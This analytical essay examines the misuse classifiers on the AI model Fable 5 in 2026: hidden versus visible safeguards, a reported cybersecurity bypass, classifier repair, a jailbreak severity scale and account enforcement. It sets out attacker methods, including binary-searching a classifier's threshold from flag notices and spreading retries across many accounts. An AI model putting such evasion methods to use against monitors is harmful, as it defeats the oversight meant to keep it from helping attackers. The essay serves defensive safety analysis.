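Fable 5 also had safeguards that gave users no notice. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the model gave degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Days after the launch, Anthropic made these safeguards visible. It warned that people can probe visible safeguards, so they would have to flag more harmless prompts to stay robust.

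Notifying users when a classifier flags their requests can help an attacker find its threshold. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from mildest to most explicit, and the classifier flags every version beyond some point. If each flag produces a notice, the attacker can try the middle version, discard half of the list, and repeat, finding the most explicit version that gets through in about ten tries. To ensure that this version is harmless, the developer has to move the threshold towards the mild end, where the classifier flags more legitimate requests. Without notices, the attacker has to judge from each answer whether the model held something back, which a novice may be unable to do.

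But hiding safeguards also deprives the developer of information, because honest users can't report a false positive if they don't know an answer was degraded. They may also act on the answer, thinking it was the model's best. Users may discover the safeguard anyway, since anyone can ask another model the same question and compare the answers. As a compromise, the developer could tell users that a fallback occurred without revealing the score or which classifier fired. An attacker could still run the search described above, which needs only the notice, but would learn less from each failure.

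### The June bypass

Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

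Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. Showing with 95% confidence that the block rate is above 99% takes about 300 attempts without a failure. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence about how well the classifier blocks variants.

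Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

While the model was offline, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that no classifier can separate offensive from defensive capability this finely. On this view, a developer can prevent such bypasses only by allowing similar requests or by removing much of the model's ability to code. The extra false alarms in July fit that argument. In September, Anthropic partly took the first option by allowing some security work it had previously blocked.

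### From a report to a new classifier

Repairing a monitor after a bypass usually involves six steps.

1. Someone reports the bypass, or the developer finds it in testing or in live traffic.
2. Staff reproduce it and rate its severity.
3. They collect or generate training examples, both harmful ones that use the technique and harmless ones that resemble them.
4. They retrain the classifier.
5. They test the new version on old attacks, new attacks and benign traffic.
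6. They release it and keep watching how often it fires.

For the first step, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where outside researchers report security flaws, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels 24 hours a day.

For the second, Anthropic drafted a scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

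- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth: how many different targets and tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Staff may raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. The first score, capability gain, depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

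If a bypass provides no capability gain, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0. In Anthropic's tests, many less capable models could produce the results in the Amazon report, so the draft scale would presumably put the reported bypass at or near CJS-0. The US government had treated the same report as grounds for export controls.

A report shows what its finder tried, which may be much less than the technique can do. If the finder tried it only on easy tasks, the zero rule could end scoring before anyone examined how broadly the technique works. Staff could still raise the level, but they would first have to explore the technique further. The company also has a commercial reason to give flaws in its own product low ratings.

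The rating determines how fast the developer responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. A developer might, for instance, lower the monitor's flagging threshold and accept more false positives until a retrained classifier is ready.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied the third and fourth steps in *Rapid Response*. They had a language model generate many variants of each jailbreak they had observed, then fine-tuned a classifier on them. With just one observed example of each strategy, this cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, but cut that of less similar attacks by a factor of only a little over 15. An attack that had worked 48% of the time would then work about 0.2% of the time if it was similar to the observed examples, and about 3.2% if it was less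 similar. At 3.2%, a script that kept retrying would need about 31 tries on average to succeed.

Developers now also generate such variants before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how staff built a collection of harmful exchanges for the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. They altered the exchanges to resemble the jailbreaks they feared most, then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks by AI agents.

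On a large service, the benign half of the fifth step takes only minutes of shadow running, so even an urgent repair doesn't have to skip it. Testing old attacks matters because retraining can change how a classifier labels inputs unrelated to the bypass. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, then confirm that it is gone. Anthropic likewise notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

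### Whether misses rose as false positives fell

In August and September, Anthropic fixed the opposite error, in which the classifier flagged harmless biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks, where a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% across the company's products. Staff consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of what to block and allow, to exempt benign uses in detail. They then updated the training data and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

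Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the post gives no miss rate, and the 85% drop in fallbacks can't be used to infer one. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, 50 of them on harmful requests, and the new one causes 1,500. If the new one still catches all 50 harmful requests, fallbacks have fallen by 85.0%. If it misses 10 of them and nothing else changes, there are 1,490 fallbacks, a drop of 85.1%, so the reduction looks slightly better even though a fifth of those harmful requests get through.

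The September update came with Fable 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* describes a 60% reduction in false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards. On the blog of the software company Waxell, Kelly quotes Anthropic as saying that users of its coding tool can expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session". Interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives.

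Part of the drop may also come from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. If Anthropic stops forbidding a kind of request, interventions fall even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the new classifiers also appear to make fewer errors. On a sample of security-related sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive, they blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's had, though more than Opus 5's did.

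The evidence on missed harmful requests is better in September than in August. According to Anthropic, the new classifiers got the maximum score on a test of recall across the categories of harmful cyber use. But a perfect score can't show how the classifiers would do on harder attacks, such as requests written to evade them.

Some of the other test data came from a filtered source. For its tests on vulnerability finding, Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. If the sample contained only exchanges the probes had flagged, it excluded any harmful ones they missed, a bias also found in studies of medical scans.

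| Date in 2026 | Effect on flags | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of bounty testing |
| 1 July | More benign coding requests flagged, with no figure | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A check that the classifier still generally fires, with no rate |
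| 1 September | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in the coding tool | Top score on a test of recall |

We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether misses rose as false positives fell. A direct test would run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful exchanges, including adaptive attacks. If the old one misses 1% and the new one misses those and another 1%, about 800 exchanges would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a modest number for a company that has collected thousands of red-teaming exchanges, but detecting a smaller rise would take many more.

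The same miss rate can be more dangerous in a more capable model, because each successful attack gets more help from it. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't state the standard or say whether the problem was misses, false positives or both. Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other, so if no threshold is acceptable, the developer has to build a better classifier or delay the model's release.

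### Defence across attempts

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough "that we can detect and prevent them before they are used at scale". How well this works depends on what happens to an attacker after a failed attempt.

Suppose each try succeeds with probability s = 0.001, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in n tries is

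1 − (1 − s)ⁿ,

which is 63% for 1,000 tries. The tries need not be literally free for this to be a problem. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100, plus a smaller charge for the prompts.

Now suppose the monitor flags a share f = 90% of tries, none of them successful, and the first flag closes the account. The remaining 9.9% fail without a flag, so the attacker can try again. The account's history ends with either a success or a flag, and the probability that the success comes first is

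s / (s + f) = 0.001 / 0.901, or about 0.11%.

Closing accounts has reduced the attacker's chance of success from 63% to about one in 900 without improving the classifier. But an attacker with 1,000 accounts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.00111)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 67%. This is slightly higher than the original 63% because some accounts survive long enough for a second try.

Enforcement therefore makes an attacker pay for more accounts, since each success now takes about 900 on average. That comes to $900 if an account costs $1 to create, or $90,000 if each one needs a convincing false identity that costs $100. The developer could also link accounts. If it used payment details or similar prompts to sort the 1,000 accounts into groups of ten, and closed a whole group at its first flag, the attacker's chance of success would fall to about 10%.

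Closing accounts at the first flag, however, would shut out too many honest users. At a flag rate of 0.05%, it would close about 26% of benign accounts within a month, while waiting for the third flag would close only 0.4%. Waiting would give the attacker about three times as many tries per account, so each success would take about 300 accounts. For most services this would be a good trade, because wrongful closures would fall by a factor of more than 60 while the number of accounts the attacker needs would fall by a factor of three.

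Fable 5's fallbacks were far too common to use as a signal for action against accounts. If 5% of sessions had a fallback, fallbacks were independent, and each user had two sessions a day, 95% of accounts would have at least one fallback in a month and 58% would have three or more. A developer with such a wide safety margin needs a separate, stricter signal, such as repeated requests in the most clearly forbidden categories.

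Assuming that tries are independent also understates the risk, because an adaptive attacker learns from failures and later tries are more likely to succeed. Once an attacker has found a jailbreak, it may work almost every time. From then on, the harm depends mainly on how often people use it and how long the repair takes. At 50 uses a day, an 18-day repair would allow 900 uses, and a two-day repair would allow 100.

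### Identity checks, trusted access and stored data

Identity checks make accounts more expensive, and they can also help a monitor judge requests that are acceptable from one person but not from another. Anthropic's list of cyber uses includes a category of high-risk work, such as breaking into a system to test its defences, where legitimate and harmful uses differ only in who does the work and with what authorisation. A hired tester and a thief can send identical prompts, so no classifier that reads only the text can judge both correctly. Most of the theorems on abstention assume that some rule is right about every input. Identical prompts like these violate that assumption, but adding the user's verified identity and authorisation to the input could restore it.

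Anthropic handles such cases through trusted access. Vetted life scientists can use its models with looser biology safeguards, and a similar programme covers security professionals. Only vetted people and organisations can directly access Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. These programmes let the company keep strict settings for the general public without blocking all professional work.

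Vetted accounts become more valuable to attackers, though. If a programme had 10,000 of them and attackers took over 0.1% each year, they would gain ten accounts with loosened safeguards annually. Limiting each exemption to one field reduces the damage. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones.

The developer also has to set up identity checks before they are needed. The June export controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so American users lost access as well.

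Stored exchanges matter at almost every stage of enforcement and repair. Anthropic said it needed its 30-day retention rule for business customers to defend against new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find false positives. A developer that deletes each exchange immediately can still block a single bad request, but it can't check who else used a newly reported technique or retrain on the examples.

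After businesses objected to the rule, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to ITPro, it keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Anthropic considers this arrangement equivalent to zero retention, though it still lets the company act against malicious use. Automated checks could look for patterns across a customer's exchanges. If Anthropic's staff can't read those exchanges, however, they may have to ask the customer for examples before repairing a bypass, and a customer who is the attacker is unlikely to provide them.
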